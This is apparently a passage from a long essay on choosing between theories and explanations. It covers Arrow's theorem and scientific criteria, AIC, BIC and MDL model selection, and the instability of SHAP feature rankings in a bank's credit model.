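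Arrow proved that no rule meets all four of his conditions when there are three or more candidates. Kuhn thought that scientists had too many acceptable rules for choosing between theories, but if Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theories, no rule is acceptable.

Majority rule shows what goes wrong. Say that biologists have three theories of why the fish in a lake are dying, which blame acid, heat and a virus, and that they rank them like this:

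| | Accuracy | Simplicity | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Acid | Heat | Virus |
| Middle | Heat | Virus | Acid |
| Worst | Virus | Acid | Heat |

The acid theory beats the heat theory on accuracy and scope, the heat theory beats the virus theory on accuracy and simplicity, and the virus theory beats the acid theory on simplicity and scope. Each theory loses to another by two criteria to one, so majority rule produces no ranking.

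The biologists could instead give a theory three points for ranking first on a criterion, two for second and one for third. All three theories then tie on six points. But this method violates independence. If new data move the virus theory above the heat theory on accuracy, with the acid theory still first, the virus theory has seven points and the acid theory has six. The virus theory now beats the acid theory, although the order of those two has not changed on any criterion.

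Arrow's proof covers every possible rule, and its main step is short when there are only two criteria. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories in the order acid, heat, virus, and simplicity ranks them heat, virus, acid. Heat ranks above virus on both criteria, so the rule must put heat above virus. The criteria disagree about acid and heat. If the rule puts acid above heat, or level with it, then it must also put acid above virus. But acid ranks above virus only on accuracy, so accuracy has overridden simplicity for that pair, and by independence it must do so whenever the criteria conflict over that pair in the same way. If the rule instead puts heat above acid, simplicity has overridden accuracy. Either way, one criterion has overridden the other, and repeating the step with the theories in other orders shows that the same criterion must do so in every conflict over every pair.

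None of this applies to a choice between only two theories, where majority rule works well. Most of Kuhn's examples are choices of this kind. But Okasha points out that many scientific choices involve more than two options. If two things tend to occur together, for example, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. Astronomers also had a third option in Brahe's system.

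### Whether a dictator is so bad

Ranking the criteria in a strict order of importance meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. This rule works for any set of rankings, never places a theory above one that beats it on every criterion, and compares two theories without reference to a third. But the first criterion is a dictator, because the others only break its ties. With accuracy first, the biologists get the ranking acid, heat, virus instead of a circle.

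Arrow's theorem can therefore serve as an argument for a strict order. If scientists have only rankings, and want to keep the other three conditions, then one criterion has to override the others whenever they conflict with it. The usual reason for banning dictators is that they override people with an equal right to be heard, but a scientist who ignores simplicity wrongs nobody. The objection to a dictatorial criterion has to be that it would lead scientists to choose worse theories.

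Some philosophers think scientists would choose better theories if one criterion were a "dictator", overriding the others whenever it favours one theory. Okasha notes that strict empiricists want fit with the data to decide whenever it can, and that Ernan McMullin gave accuracy a special role because he saw it as an end in itself and the other criteria as valuable only as signs of it. Marcel Weber has proposed fruitfulness as the dictator instead. Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, answers Weber that banning dictators does not require equal weights, since a criterion can be by far the most important without settling every case by itself.

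One of the two problems Okasha sees with making accuracy the dictator is that somebody still has to rank the other criteria, and it is unclear how. If the two astronomers' systems tied on accuracy, that ranking would decide between them. Ptolemy would win if consistency came next, and Copernicus would win if the number of circles did. If Copernicus's system was slightly more accurate, it would win because he used more recent observations, which has nothing to do with whether the Earth moves. It would lose that advantage as soon as somebody updated Ptolemy's system.

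Data also contain errors. A complicated theory can fit past data better by fitting the errors as well, and will then predict new data worse, which is why statisticians give up some fit for simplicity. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, adds that because accuracy matters so much, scientists should give up some fit too, which makes theories more accurate in the long run.

Okasha accepts that if data had no errors, it would make sense always to prefer the theory that fits better. The objection is therefore weaker for explanations of a computer model. A bank can run its lending model as often as it likes and see exactly what it outputs, so there is much less error to fit by mistake. In that case, the main objection to putting fidelity first is the practical one from the last section, that the most faithful explanation is a list of 400 conditions.

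### Theories can't change places on every criterion

Morreau's main reply to Okasha is that a rule for choosing between theories doesn't need an unrestricted domain, because it doesn't have to handle rankings that can never arise. A voter who prefers one candidate might have preferred another. But Ptolemy's system couldn't have had fewer circles than Copernicus's, because a system with fewer circles would have been a different system. Rankings by simplicity are fixed by the theories themselves, though rankings by accuracy can change with the data.

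He illustrates this with a simplified model of science that has two criteria, fit and simplicity. One example has seven theories, which can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed. An unrestricted rule would therefore have to handle 47,293², or more than two billion, pairs of rankings. In the example, at most 511 pairs can occur, one for each possible body of data.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, conceded the point about unrestricted domains, though he had some doubt that a theory's simplicity is so fixed. The philosopher David Hull, for instance, thought of a theory as a lineage of ideas, like Darwinism, which can change a good deal and remain the same theory. But Okasha did not accept that the threat had gone, since other researchers had shown that Arrow's result also holds for many smaller sets of rankings, and nobody had settled the case where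 one ranking is fixed and the other can vary freely.

John Weymark gave him a partial answer. If neither criterion produces ties, some rules meet the remaining conditions, but in any group of three theories the order of at least one pair depends on a single criterion. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, a later preprint, James Nguyen pointed out in 2019 a proof that Arrow's other conditions are compatible on Morreau's restricted domain.

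An example shows why Morreau is right and how little this may help. Suppose the order of simplicity is always heat, virus, acid, with heat the simplest, while the order of accuracy can be anything. A rule that puts the simplest theory first and ranks the others by accuracy always gives a ranking, and it meets the Pareto condition and independence. Neither criterion is a dictator, because heat ranks first even when it is the least accurate, and acid ranks above virus whenever it is more accurate, even though it is less simple. But no biologist should use this rule, because it ranks heat first even if every measurement counts against it.

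The rule is also arbitrary. It can favor a theory of heat over a more accurate one for being simpler, and then favor a theory of acid over a simpler one for being more accurate. Morreau calls a rule neutral if it avoids this, giving the same verdict on any two pairs of theories that compare in the same way on every criterion.

Morreau proves that the impossibility returns for neutral rules if the domain is "rich", so that none can both meet the Pareto condition and avoid a dictator. A domain is rich if, for every way that three theories could compare on the criteria, some three theories do compare in that way, given some body of data. In his simplified model, twelve theories and 52 bodies of data are enough to make the domain rich. He leaves open whether real science is rich.

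This result matters more than Arrow's original theorem for anyone who wants a single order of priorities, because a rule meant to treat all cases alike has to be neutral. Morreau thinks neutrality is reasonable within a field but sees no reason why fit and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics.

### Using more than rankings

The rules so far use only the ranking of the theories on each criterion, which doesn't show whether the most accurate theory is far ahead or barely ahead. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's problem disappears if an election rule can also use how much each voter would gain from each outcome, as long as the gains of different voters are comparable. Measuring each voter's gains more precisely isn't enough if they can't be compared with other voters' gains.

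Okasha applies this to theories. He doesn't think scientists need a common unit for accuracy and scope. If each has a natural zero, they can say that one theory has 10% less scope than its rival but is 15% more accurate. One possible rule is to multiply the two ratios. Since 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035, the theory with less scope wins by 3.5%, and changing the units of either measure doesn't affect the result.

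His main example is Bayesian reasoning, which multiplies a theory's prior probability (how plausible it was before the evidence) by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true). If one theory has a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.5, and its rival has 0.6 and 0.1, the products are 0.10 and 0.06, so the first theory wins. If the rival's likelihood were 0.4 instead, its product would be 0.24 and it would win. The first theory has the lower prior and the higher likelihood in both cases, so a rule that used only rankings would give the same verdict both times.

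But extra information allows many rules. If the scientists in the earlier example think that scope matters twice as much as accuracy, they can square the ratio for scope. The product is then 0.81 × 1.15, or about 0.93, and the other theory wins. Okasha concludes that avoiding Arrow's result in this way seems to bring back Kuhn's problem, with many acceptable rules and no way to choose between them. He leaves open whether further conditions could narrow the rules down to one, and notes that Bayesians have arguments for why their own rule is correct.

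Stegenga doubts that scientists often have this kind of information. In the 1940s, biologists disagreed about whether genes consist of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters that scientists could count to measure its simplicity. We can probably only rank theories by fruitfulness, not measure how much they differ in it. Even when a number is available, he argues, it partly reflects a convention. Scientists usually measure a theory's misfit by adding up the squares of its errors, but they could use fourth powers, and the choice can change which theory fits better. A theory with four errors of 1 has a misfit of 4 either way, while a theory with a single error of 1.8 has a misfit of 3.24 with squares and 10.5 with fourth powers.

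Stegenga also asks where Kuhn's values fit into the Bayesian example. If simplicity and scope help determine a theory's prior probability, scientists need a rule for converting them into a probability, and Arrow's conditions apply to that rule too.

Okasha replied that they hardly disagree. He said he had claimed only that richer information is available in some cases, and that the Bayesian example illustrated how an escape could work. This fairly answers the charge that he claimed too much, but it doesn't show how to turn simplicity and scope into a prior.

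The bank's explanations are among the easier cases. Fidelity, coverage and the number of conditions are all numerical, so Arrow's theorem is not much of a problem. The bank faces Kuhn's problem instead, because it can make any of the four explanations rank first by choosing suitable weights.

### Reading a criterion differently

Some philosophers think the vagueness of Kuhn's values can help. If the biologists' rankings lead to a circle, the biologists can ask whether one of the criteria has another reasonable interpretation. Perhaps they measured simplicity by counting assumptions, but counting causes instead would put virus above heat. Virus would then beat both other theories by two criteria to one. With three theories, three criteria and no ties, only 12 of the 216 possible sets of rankings lead to a circle. In each of those, swapping two neighbouring theories in one ranking is enough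 to break it.

Unfortunately, more than one swap would settle the choice. Heat wins if the biologists reinterpret accuracy so that heat moves above acid, but acid wins if they reinterpret scope so that acid moves above virus. They can always reach a decision this way, but it depends on which criterion they choose to reconsider, and a biologist who already likes the virus theory will be tempted to decide that simplicity is the unclear one. So this approach also leads to Kuhn's view.

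### Grades instead of rankings

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that scientists grade theories, much as reviewers grade grant applications. A grade contains more information than a rank, because a theory can come first with a Fair or with an Excellent. Unlike exact measurement, grading is also something that scientists can do for almost any theory. He suggests how an astronomer around 1600 might have graded the two systems:

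| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very Good |

We can combine the grades by turning them into points, but nothing fixes how many points each grade is worth. If Very Good is worth 7 points, Good 5, Fair 3 and Bad 1, both systems get 13. Ptolemy wins if Fair is raised to 4, and Copernicus wins if Bad is raised to 2 instead.

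Boyer-Kassem prefers Majority Judgment, a voting method by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki that ranks options by their middle grade. Here the middle grade is Good for both systems, so the method compares the grades on either side of it. Ptolemy's are Good and Fair, and Copernicus's are Very Good and Bad. Ptolemy wins because his grades lie closer together. If simplicity counts double, each system has four grades. The middle two are Good and Fair for Ptolemy and Very Good and Good for Copernicus, so Copernicus wins.

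Arrow's impossibility disappears when theories are graded. Boyer-Kassem lists eight conditions, including a version of independence, and shows that infinitely many rules meet them. He then adds a ninth to limit the damage from a mistaken or exaggerated grade. Suppose one theory is ahead overall, but a criterion gives the other a higher grade. Changing that criterion's grades should neither raise the trailing theory's overall result nor lower the leader's. No rule meets this condition for all pairs of theories. But if the condition applies only to pairs on which the criteria pull in opposite directions, Majority Judgment is the only rule that meets all nine.

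This is the closest anyone in the debate comes to a single rule, but it doesn't give a single order of priorities, because scientists still have to supply the weights. Boyer-Kassem accepts this and presents his method as a precise version of Kuhn's thesis. He also allows scientists to rank theories by accuracy first and use their grades on the other virtues only to break ties, so the method doesn't settle whether accuracy should always override the other virtues.

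The result can also depend on a single grade. If the astronomer had given Copernicus a Fair for consistency instead of a Bad, Copernicus would have won with equal weights. The method also requires comparing grades across criteria, since it counts a Good for simplicity as worth as much as a Good for accuracy. Stegenga thinks scientists can seldom make such comparisons.

Groups must also choose the order in which they combine grades. They can first combine each scientist's grades into an overall grade for each theory, or first combine all the scientists' grades on each criterion. Boyer-Kassem gives an example with three scientists, three criteria and equal weights in which the same grades lead to different choices of theory depending on the order. He recommends starting with each scientist's overall grade in most cases, since scientists can then disagree about which criteria matter and what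 they mean. But the group then cannot justify its choice by citing a shared verdict on, say, simplicity.

### When scientists don't need to agree on weights

Scientists often settle on one theory, which is puzzling if they weigh the criteria differently. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* explains that sometimes one theory beats its rivals on every criterion, so it wins whatever the weights. The preprint's examples are Newton's physics against Descartes's, and Darwin's theory against creationism.

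At first, choosing between Ptolemy and Copernicus meant deciding how much consistency was worth compared with simplicity, because Ptolemy had the advantage on consistency. Kepler later made the Sun-centred system more accurate, and Newton removed Ptolemy's advantage by providing a physics in which the Earth could move. After that, nobody had to weigh consistency against simplicity to choose between the two systems.

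This could happen only because some astronomers had worked on the new system while it still conflicted with physics. Kuhn points out that the improvements in accuracy would never have come if Kepler or someone else had not found other reasons to choose the system. According to the preprint, he also argued that differing priorities spread the risk of backing a new theory. If every astronomer had followed a rule that put consistency with accepted physics above simplicity, all of them would have stayed with Ptolemy. A single rule can therefore be bad for a community even if it would be sensible for any one member.

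The argument from risk applies to deciding what to work on. It doesn't help a bank that has to send one explanation to one applicant today, and it doesn't show that a fixed rule is impossible. A strict order is a fixed rule, and so are multiplication and Majority Judgment once someone has chosen the weights. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out any of these for someone who will accept a dictator or can supply more than rankings. But none of these philosophers gives a reason for using the same weights for every purpose. A particular purpose might determine the weights if success is measurable. For example, someone who only wants to predict the next observation can ask how much fit to give up for simplicity to predict it best.

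## Fitting a curve: how much accuracy one more parameter must buy

Statisticians have worked out how much fit to give up for a simpler model when the goal is to predict the next observation. Their work is also the best argument that the desiderata need no ranking. If we want short theories only because they predict better, then fit and parsimony both contribute to predictive accuracy, and we can add their contributions together.

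Suppose a plant grows exactly 2 cm a week. A gardener measures it imprecisely after one, two and three weeks and writes down 2.5, 3.5 and 6.5 cm. The best straight line is height = 0.17 + 2 × weeks, which misses the measurements by up to 0.67 cm. A parabola has three adjustable numbers (parameters) instead of two and can pass through all three points exactly. But after four weeks the plant will be 8 cm tall, and the line predicts 8.2 cm while the parabola predicts 11.5 cm. The parabola has fitted the gardener's errors as well as the plant's growth. Statisticians call this overfitting.

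The review *Information criteria for model selection* (Zhang, Yang and Ding, 2023) shows by how much additional parameters exaggerate a formula's accuracy. Let σ² be the average squared error of a measurement. Each parameter absorbs some of the error in the old data, which on average lowers the sum of squared misses there by σ² and raises the sum on new data by σ². So a formula with k parameters looks better than it is by 2kσ², and an analyst can correct for this by adding 2kσ² to its sum of squared misses on the old data. This calculation underlies Morreau's point that scientists should give up some fit for the sake of accuracy.

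### Two prices for a parameter

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the 1970s, extends this correction to many kinds of model. Gideon Schwarz published its main rival, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), in 1978.

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and ln is the natural logarithm. L is the likelihood, meaning the probability that the model gives to the observed data when its parameters have their best-fitting values. The analyst calculates the score for every candidate model and picks the lowest. (Okasha uses AIC as an example of a rule that avoids Arrow's theorem by using numbers instead of rankings.)

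With 1,000 observations, one more parameter is worth including under AIC if it raises 2 ln L by more than 2, and under BIC if it raises 2 ln L by more than ln 1,000, which is about 6.9. If it raises 2 ln L by 5, AIC improves by 3 and BIC gets worse by 1.9, so an analyst using AIC keeps the parameter and one using BIC drops it. This is a large disagreement, because raising 2 ln L by 5 makes the data 12 times as probable, yet the factor must exceed about 32, the square root of 1,000, under BIC.

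Adding a useless parameter also raises 2 ln L slightly by chance. In large samples, the increase exceeds 2 about 16% of the time and 6.9 about 0.9% of the time. As the data grow, BIC's threshold rises, so its false-alarm rate falls towards zero, while AIC's false-alarm rate stays at about 16%.

Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, shows the effect in a simulation. The true curve was a cubic, and the candidates were polynomials of degree one to five. These are the shares of 1,000 runs in which each criterion picked the cubic:

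| Observations | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| 50 | 74.9% | 92.1% |
| 250 | 79.7% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 77.5% | 98.5% |

### The aims behind the prices

AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data, while BIC approximates how probable the model is, given the data. To find that probability, we have to average the likelihood over all the values a parameter might have had, including the many that fit badly. The range of values that fit well shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of data points, n, grows, so under BIC each added parameter must multiply the likelihood by √n.

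If the true model is among the candidates, BIC selects it as the data grow. If reality is more complicated than every candidate, AIC does better, because the model it selects predicts almost as well as the best candidate once there are enough data.

Zhang and colleagues call it an oversimplification to say that AIC is for prediction and BIC is for explanation. When a few strong effects stand out, BIC can predict better than AIC, because selecting by AIC adds useless parameters. And a researcher looking for disease genes in a small pilot study may prefer AIC even though she wants to explain the disease, since a larger study can remove a false lead but may never recover a gene she missed. BIC can also select a short model that is less accurate, however much data there is. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives pairs of models in which BIC almost always ends up choosing the smaller one,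 although the larger one predicts new data better.

### Whether one criterion can have both strengths

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no criterion can both find the true model as data grow and match AIC's worst-case predictive accuracy.

The result concerns regression, where the data are values of an unknown function plus normally distributed errors, and the candidate models are linear in their parameters. As Song sets them out, Yang's conditions are:

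- One candidate is a special case of a larger one, as a flat line is a special case of a sloping line.
- The larger model contains a pattern φ that is orthogonal to everything in the smaller one at the observed points, which means that the smaller model cannot imitate any part of it. The average of φ² over those points stays between two positive constants once n is large enough.
- Some function in the smaller model belongs to no candidate except those that contain the whole smaller model.

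These conditions are mild, and ordinary lists of nested models meet them. A method's error here is the expected squared error of its estimated function, averaged over the observed points. Its worst-case error is the largest value this can take for any true function in the larger model. The best methods make the worst-case error shrink in proportion to 1/n. Yang proved that if a method finds the true model as the data grow, then n times its worst-case error goes to infinity. AIC achieves the best rate if the number of candidates with m parameters is at most e^(cm) for some constant c.

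The simplest case has one slope, y = βx + error, where the errors have variance 1 and x² averages 1. BIC keeps the slope only if its estimated size exceeds √(ln n / n), which is 0.083 for n = 1,000 observations. If the true slope is half that, BIC drops it about nine times in ten. Treating the slope as zero gives a squared error of 0.0017, while always estimating it gives 0.001 on average, so dropping it makes the squared error 1.7 times as large. For a slope at half the threshold for each sample size, this ratio is 3.5 with a million observations and 5.2 with a billion.

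The ratio grows slowly but without limit. Any method that finds the true model as data grow has the same problem, because its test must keep getting stricter, relative to the noise, to exclude useless slopes, and a stricter test misses larger real slopes. AIC's test doesn't get stricter, so its ratio doesn't grow.

Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, object that the proof depends on extreme cases. The troublesome slope has to shrink as the data grow, just fast enough to stay below the threshold. If it instead stays above the threshold by a small fixed proportion, the method almost always finds it with enough data, and the method's error shrinks faster than the usual rate. They show that one method can have both strengths if we exclude the troublesome sequences of slopes.

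They are right that real slopes don't shrink when an analyst collects more data. But an analyst with 1,000 observations doesn't know the slope, and at any sample size some slopes lie in the bad range. Whether she should worry about them depends on how serious a large error would be for her. An engineer setting a safety margin and a biologist looking for a law of growth could reasonably disagree about this.

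Analysts can combine other strengths of the two criteria. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) offers an index, calculated from the data, that indicates whether the situation suits AIC or BIC. An analyst who chooses between them this way can predict about as well as the best candidate model in both situations, though without the worst-case guarantee. Zhang and colleagues describe another method, the bridge criterion, in which the penalty for each added parameter falls as the model grows. With 1,000 observations, the penalty is 100 for the first parameter, 10 for the tenth and 2 for the fiftieth. The penalties are therefore more like BIC's for small models and more like AIC's for large ones.

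### Counting in bits

The minimum description length principle (MDL) instead compares models by message length. You could send a friend a year of daily temperatures by sending every number, or by sending a formula for the seasons and then the corrections. A good formula adds less to the message than it saves, because the corrections are shorter than the full temperatures. According to MDL, the best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

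An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for data to which the model gives probability p. The parameters need sending too, but only to a precision of about 1/√n, since the data can't determine them any more finely. That takes ½ log₂ n bits each, so the total is

−log₂ L + (k/2) log₂ n

Multiplying this by 2 ln 2 gives BIC exactly. With 1,000 observations, encoding a parameter takes about 5 bits. The parameter that raised 2 ln L by 5 shortens the encoding of the data by only 3.6 bits, so MDL drops it as well.

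We can apply MDL to explanations of computer models, including language models, and put several desiderata on one scale. Suppose each condition in the bank's four explanations takes 10 bits to write. To recover all 1,000 decisions from an explanation, we also have to list the applicants for whom it is wrong and use one bit for each applicant it doesn't cover.

| Explanation | Bits for the rules | Bits for corrections and gaps | Total | Total for 10,000 applicants |
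|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full rule list | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | **4,000** |
| B: 12-condition tree | 120 | 464 | **584** | 4,804 |
| C: rule for some refusals | 20 | 869 | 889 | 8,728 |
| D: one cut-off | 10 | 755 | 765 | 7,605 |

Poor fidelity, length and lack of coverage all add bits to the total, and nobody had to say how important each one is. This method selects B, which no strict order of importance could do. I think this is the most attractive form of the argument for measuring all three in a single unit.

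But which explanation is best depends on how many decisions it has to account for. The last column shows the totals for ten times as many applicants, assuming the same error rates and coverage. The full rule list is best there, because its length is fixed while the lists of corrections grow. (For 1,000 applicants the full rule list is far too long, since writing down every decision would take only 1,000 bits.) Someone reviewing a single branch should therefore prefer a different explanation from someone reviewing the whole bank. The total does not include stability.

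The winner also depends on the coding language. If a bank employee has a manual that numbers all the bank's rules, it takes only a few bits to tell her which of them the model uses, so A is the shortest for her. A refused applicant has no manual, so A may not be the shortest for him. A dictionary of fixed length can translate between general-purpose languages, and its length matters less as the data grow, but an explanation for one person is usually short enough for the dictionary to matter.

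Statisticians face a similar choice. Zhang and colleagues stress that people can apply the MDL principle in several ways, and that some codings give a penalty of the same order as AIC's instead of BIC's. With many candidate variables, the message must also encode which ones the model uses. Identifying 3 variables out of 1,000 takes about 27 bits, nearly twice the 15 bits for the three parameters.

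### Explanatory values as parts of a probability

The most ambitious proposal covers nearly everything people want from an explanation. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that explanatory values are parts of a Bayesian calculation. For an explanation E and facts x₁ to xₙ, which together make up x, they write

ln p(E | x) = Σ ln p(xᵢ | E) + ln [p(x | E) / Π p(xᵢ | E)] + Σ ln Tᵢ(E) + ln π(E) + constant

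The left side is the logarithm of the explanation's probability given the facts. The first term on the right, descriptiveness, measures how well the explanation predicts each fact separately. The second, co-explanation, measures how much better it predicts the facts together than separately. The T terms are values we can judge before seeing any data, such as simplicity, and π stands for background knowledge, such as how common a disease is.

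For example, suppose two diseases each cause a fever in half of patients and a rash in half. In the first disease the two symptoms always occur together, and in the second they are independent. For a patient with both symptoms, the diseases are equal on descriptiveness, but the combination has a probability of 0.5 under the first and 0.25 under the second, so the first is ahead by ln 2 on co-explanation. If the second disease is three times as common, it is ahead by ln 3 on background knowledge, which makes it the more probable diagnosis.

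Every term here has a weight of 1, because the formula is Bayes' rule written in logarithms, whereas the bank's manager could choose her weights. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use these fixed weights to diagnose bad reasoning. A conspiracy theory often does well on the first two terms because it accounts for odd facts and links them together, but its believers give too little weight to simplicity, or to background knowledge about which institutions to trust.

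This is an answer to the claim that explanatory values can't be compared, but it leaves open the prior, which is where simplicity comes in. Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that the right measure of simplicity generally depends on context and might be a count of causes, parameters or words. They also write that "what makes a weighting virtuous varies across contexts". This is compatible with weights of 1 if the context changes what goes into the terms, but then people who disagreed about weights will disagree about priors instead.

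Even a prior that looks neutral can favour larger models. With 1,000 candidate variables, there are 1,000 models with one variable and about 166 million with three. If every model gets the same prior probability, the correct model is about 166,000 times as likely to have three variables as one, before any data are considered. Statisticians have developed versions of BIC that give smaller models higher priors, and one version includes an extra number that the analyst chooses.

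Some reasons for preferring simple explanations have nothing to do with probability. Wojtowicz and DeDeo mention that they are easier to remember, teach and apply without mistakes. A teacher may choose one for those reasons, but if she counts them as part of the prior, the result is no longer the probability that the explanation is true. Forecasters face a separate problem, because Yang proves that Bayesian model averaging, which weights each candidate's predictions by its probability, can't achieve the best worst-case rate either.

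Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into “inference to the best explanation”*, objects that the calculation counts the same explanatory fault sometimes in the likelihood and sometimes in the prior. Mars is brightest when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. This follows from the geometry alone in Copernicus's theory, but Ptolemy's needs the coincidence that Norton pointed out, a circle that turns in step with the Sun. If Ptolemy's theory leaves the speeds open, the coincidence lowers its likelihood. If the theory includes the right speeds, its likelihood is perfect and the coincidence lowers its prior instead.

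Lange accepts that both versions come out less probable than Copernicus's, as they should. With made-up numbers, one version might have a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.001, and the other a prior of 0.0006 and a likelihood of 1, but the product is the same. So the objection doesn't matter much to somebody who only wants to know which theory to believe, but it matters more to somebody who asks why, because the formula has no single term for the fault an astronomer would point to.

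Lange thinks that no list of virtues always makes an explanation better, and that we should look for the kind of explanation a particular fact probably has. For example, the Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and, on average, about 400 times as far away, so they look the same size. A common cause would be a more satisfying explanation than coincidence, but the evidence favours coincidence.

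### Where the choice goes

Once the aim is fixed, these methods can settle a trade-off that weights left open. A forecaster who wants protection against the worst case can set a penalty of 2 per parameter without relying on her own preference for brevity, whereas the bank's manager had no such basis for her weights. This counts against the strongest claim, that no order or trade-off is right even for one use. The claim that different uses need different orders or trade-offs is unaffected, because the reasons for choosing a penalty of 2 or 6.9 still come from the use.

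The choice is easier to argue about in this form because people can check whether a forecast has to be safe in the worst case, how many decisions an auditor must reconstruct, or what a reader already knows. It is much harder to check whether someone values parsimony at 0.15.

The bank's model outputs, though, contain no measurement error, so σ² is zero and the argument from prediction gives the bank no reason to shorten its explanation. The bank wants a shorter one because people have to read it, and neither AIC nor BIC measures how hard an explanation is to read.

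## Naming the top factor in a credit model: faithful, stable or complete

Naming the input that matters most is one of the shortest explanations a bank can give of its model. It is easy to read, but the top input may change the next time the bank trains the model.

Suppose the model uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of income that goes on repaying debt. People with high incomes tend to have low ratios, so each input carries much of the information in the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, put the correlation between the two in lending data at about 0.7 to 0.85, ignoring its sign. They warn that retraining on the same data can change which of the two ranks first, even if only the random seed differs. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as which past loans the program uses for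 each part of the model.

Their main example is gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, added one at a time. Each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. If the first tree sorts applicants by income, it also removes many of the errors that the debt ratio could have corrected, so later trees rely less on the ratio. With another seed, the first tree may use the ratio, and later trees then rely less on income. The two models can predict default equally well.

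To compare the inputs, Caraker and colleagues mostly use SHAP, a popular feature attribution method. SHAP starts from the model's average output, fills in an applicant's details one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. These changes depend on the order of the steps, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders to give each detail a score. The average size of income's score over many applicants shows how much income matters in the model as a whole.

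### Three properties of a ranking

Write φ(income, f) for the attribution of income in model f. A ranking of the inputs is

- **faithful** to f if it puts income above the debt ratio whenever φ(income, f) > φ(ratio, f), and likewise for every other pair;
- **stable** if it is the same for every model that the training could produce;
- **complete** if it puts one input above the other in every pair.

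"Complete" here means covering every pair of inputs rather than every case, so a ranking that applies to every applicant is still incomplete if it leaves income and the debt ratio tied. "Faithful" is narrower than fidelity because the ranking only has to agree with the attributions, however good or bad those are.

The theorem applies to models that have the Rashomon property, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Models have this property if, for any two inputs in a correlated group, one model gives the first input the higher attribution and another gives it to the second. The proof takes four steps:

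1. Assume that some ranking is faithful, stable and complete.
2. Because it is complete, it puts one input above the other. Say it puts income above the debt ratio.
3. Because it is stable, it does so for every model, including one in which the debt ratio has the higher attribution.
4. But a ranking that is faithful to that model has to put the debt ratio above income, so the assumption was false.

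If the ranking puts the debt ratio first, it contradicts the model that favours income. One pair of models that disagree like this is enough for the proof, and the same steps work for the attributions for a single applicant.

This is much simpler than Arrow's theorem, which covers rules that can use every voter's preferences. Here one fixed ranking has to match every model, which Caraker and colleagues accept is trivially impossible once two models disagree. The interesting question is how often models disagree.

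### When retraining changes the order

If income and the debt ratio were interchangeable, so that swapping them in the data left the pattern of defaults the same, every model would have an equally accurate counterpart with the two inputs swapped. If training also treated the inputs alike, each would rank higher half the time.

Real inputs are seldom exactly interchangeable. If Δ is the average gap between two attributions and σ is how much that gap varies from model to model (its standard deviation), the less common order appears in a share of models of about

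Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This comes to 50% when there is no gap, 31% when the gap is half of σ, 16% when it equals σ and 2% when it is twice σ.

Correlation alone is therefore not enough, because the inputs also have to be about equally important. In medical data on breast tumours, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, swapped in only 2%. (Some of the swapping came from scoring each model on different patients. Keeping the patients the same cut the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435, where "unstable" means a flip rate above 10%.)

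The evidence from lending is mixed. In data from the loan platform Lending Club, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much and their order never became unstable. In artificial data that Caraker and colleagues built to resemble American credit records, income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped places in the ranking only 8% of the time. The even split in their opening example is therefore possible, but they did not find it in loan data.

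Another of their simulations shows a much larger effect. They gave 25 models five related inputs, including salary, bonus and overtime, and ran 10,000 loan applications through each one. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model the bank used.

A bank could avoid the swapping by switching off the random choices in training, as long as the training data stayed the same. When Caraker and colleagues did this, 50 models trained on the same data produced identical rankings. But when they trained each model on a different 80% of the data, with no other source of randomness, 45 pairs were unstable. A bank that adds new loans to its records every year would face the same problem.

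### Explaining one model or averaging over many

A bank that gives up stability can explain the one model it uses and accept that the ranking of factors may change when it retrains the model. If two inputs are interchangeable, two separately trained models will rank them in opposite orders half the time.

A bank that gives up completeness can train many models, average their attributions and report a tie when the average doesn't clearly separate two inputs. Caraker and colleagues call their version of this DASH. It leaves the bank's decisions alone, because the extra models serve only to explain. To see whether two inputs tie, they calculate

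Z = |average gap| / (σ / √M)

where M is the number of models, and treat a Z below 1.96 as a tie. With 25 models and a σ of 0.10, an average gap of 0.02 gives a Z of 1, so the bank reports a tie. An average gap of 0.06 gives a Z of 3, so it can say which input matters more.

Averaging over more models can break a tie if there is a real gap. Getting the order wrong at most 5% of the time takes about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, or 68 for a gap (Δ) of 0.02. The hardest pair in the tumour data would need about 120, and averages over 25 models still disagreed about that pair 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no disagreement at 50, but they trained only 50 models for this test, so they presumably had only one average. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that the benefit of averaging grows with the correlation and is clearest from 0.7 upwards.

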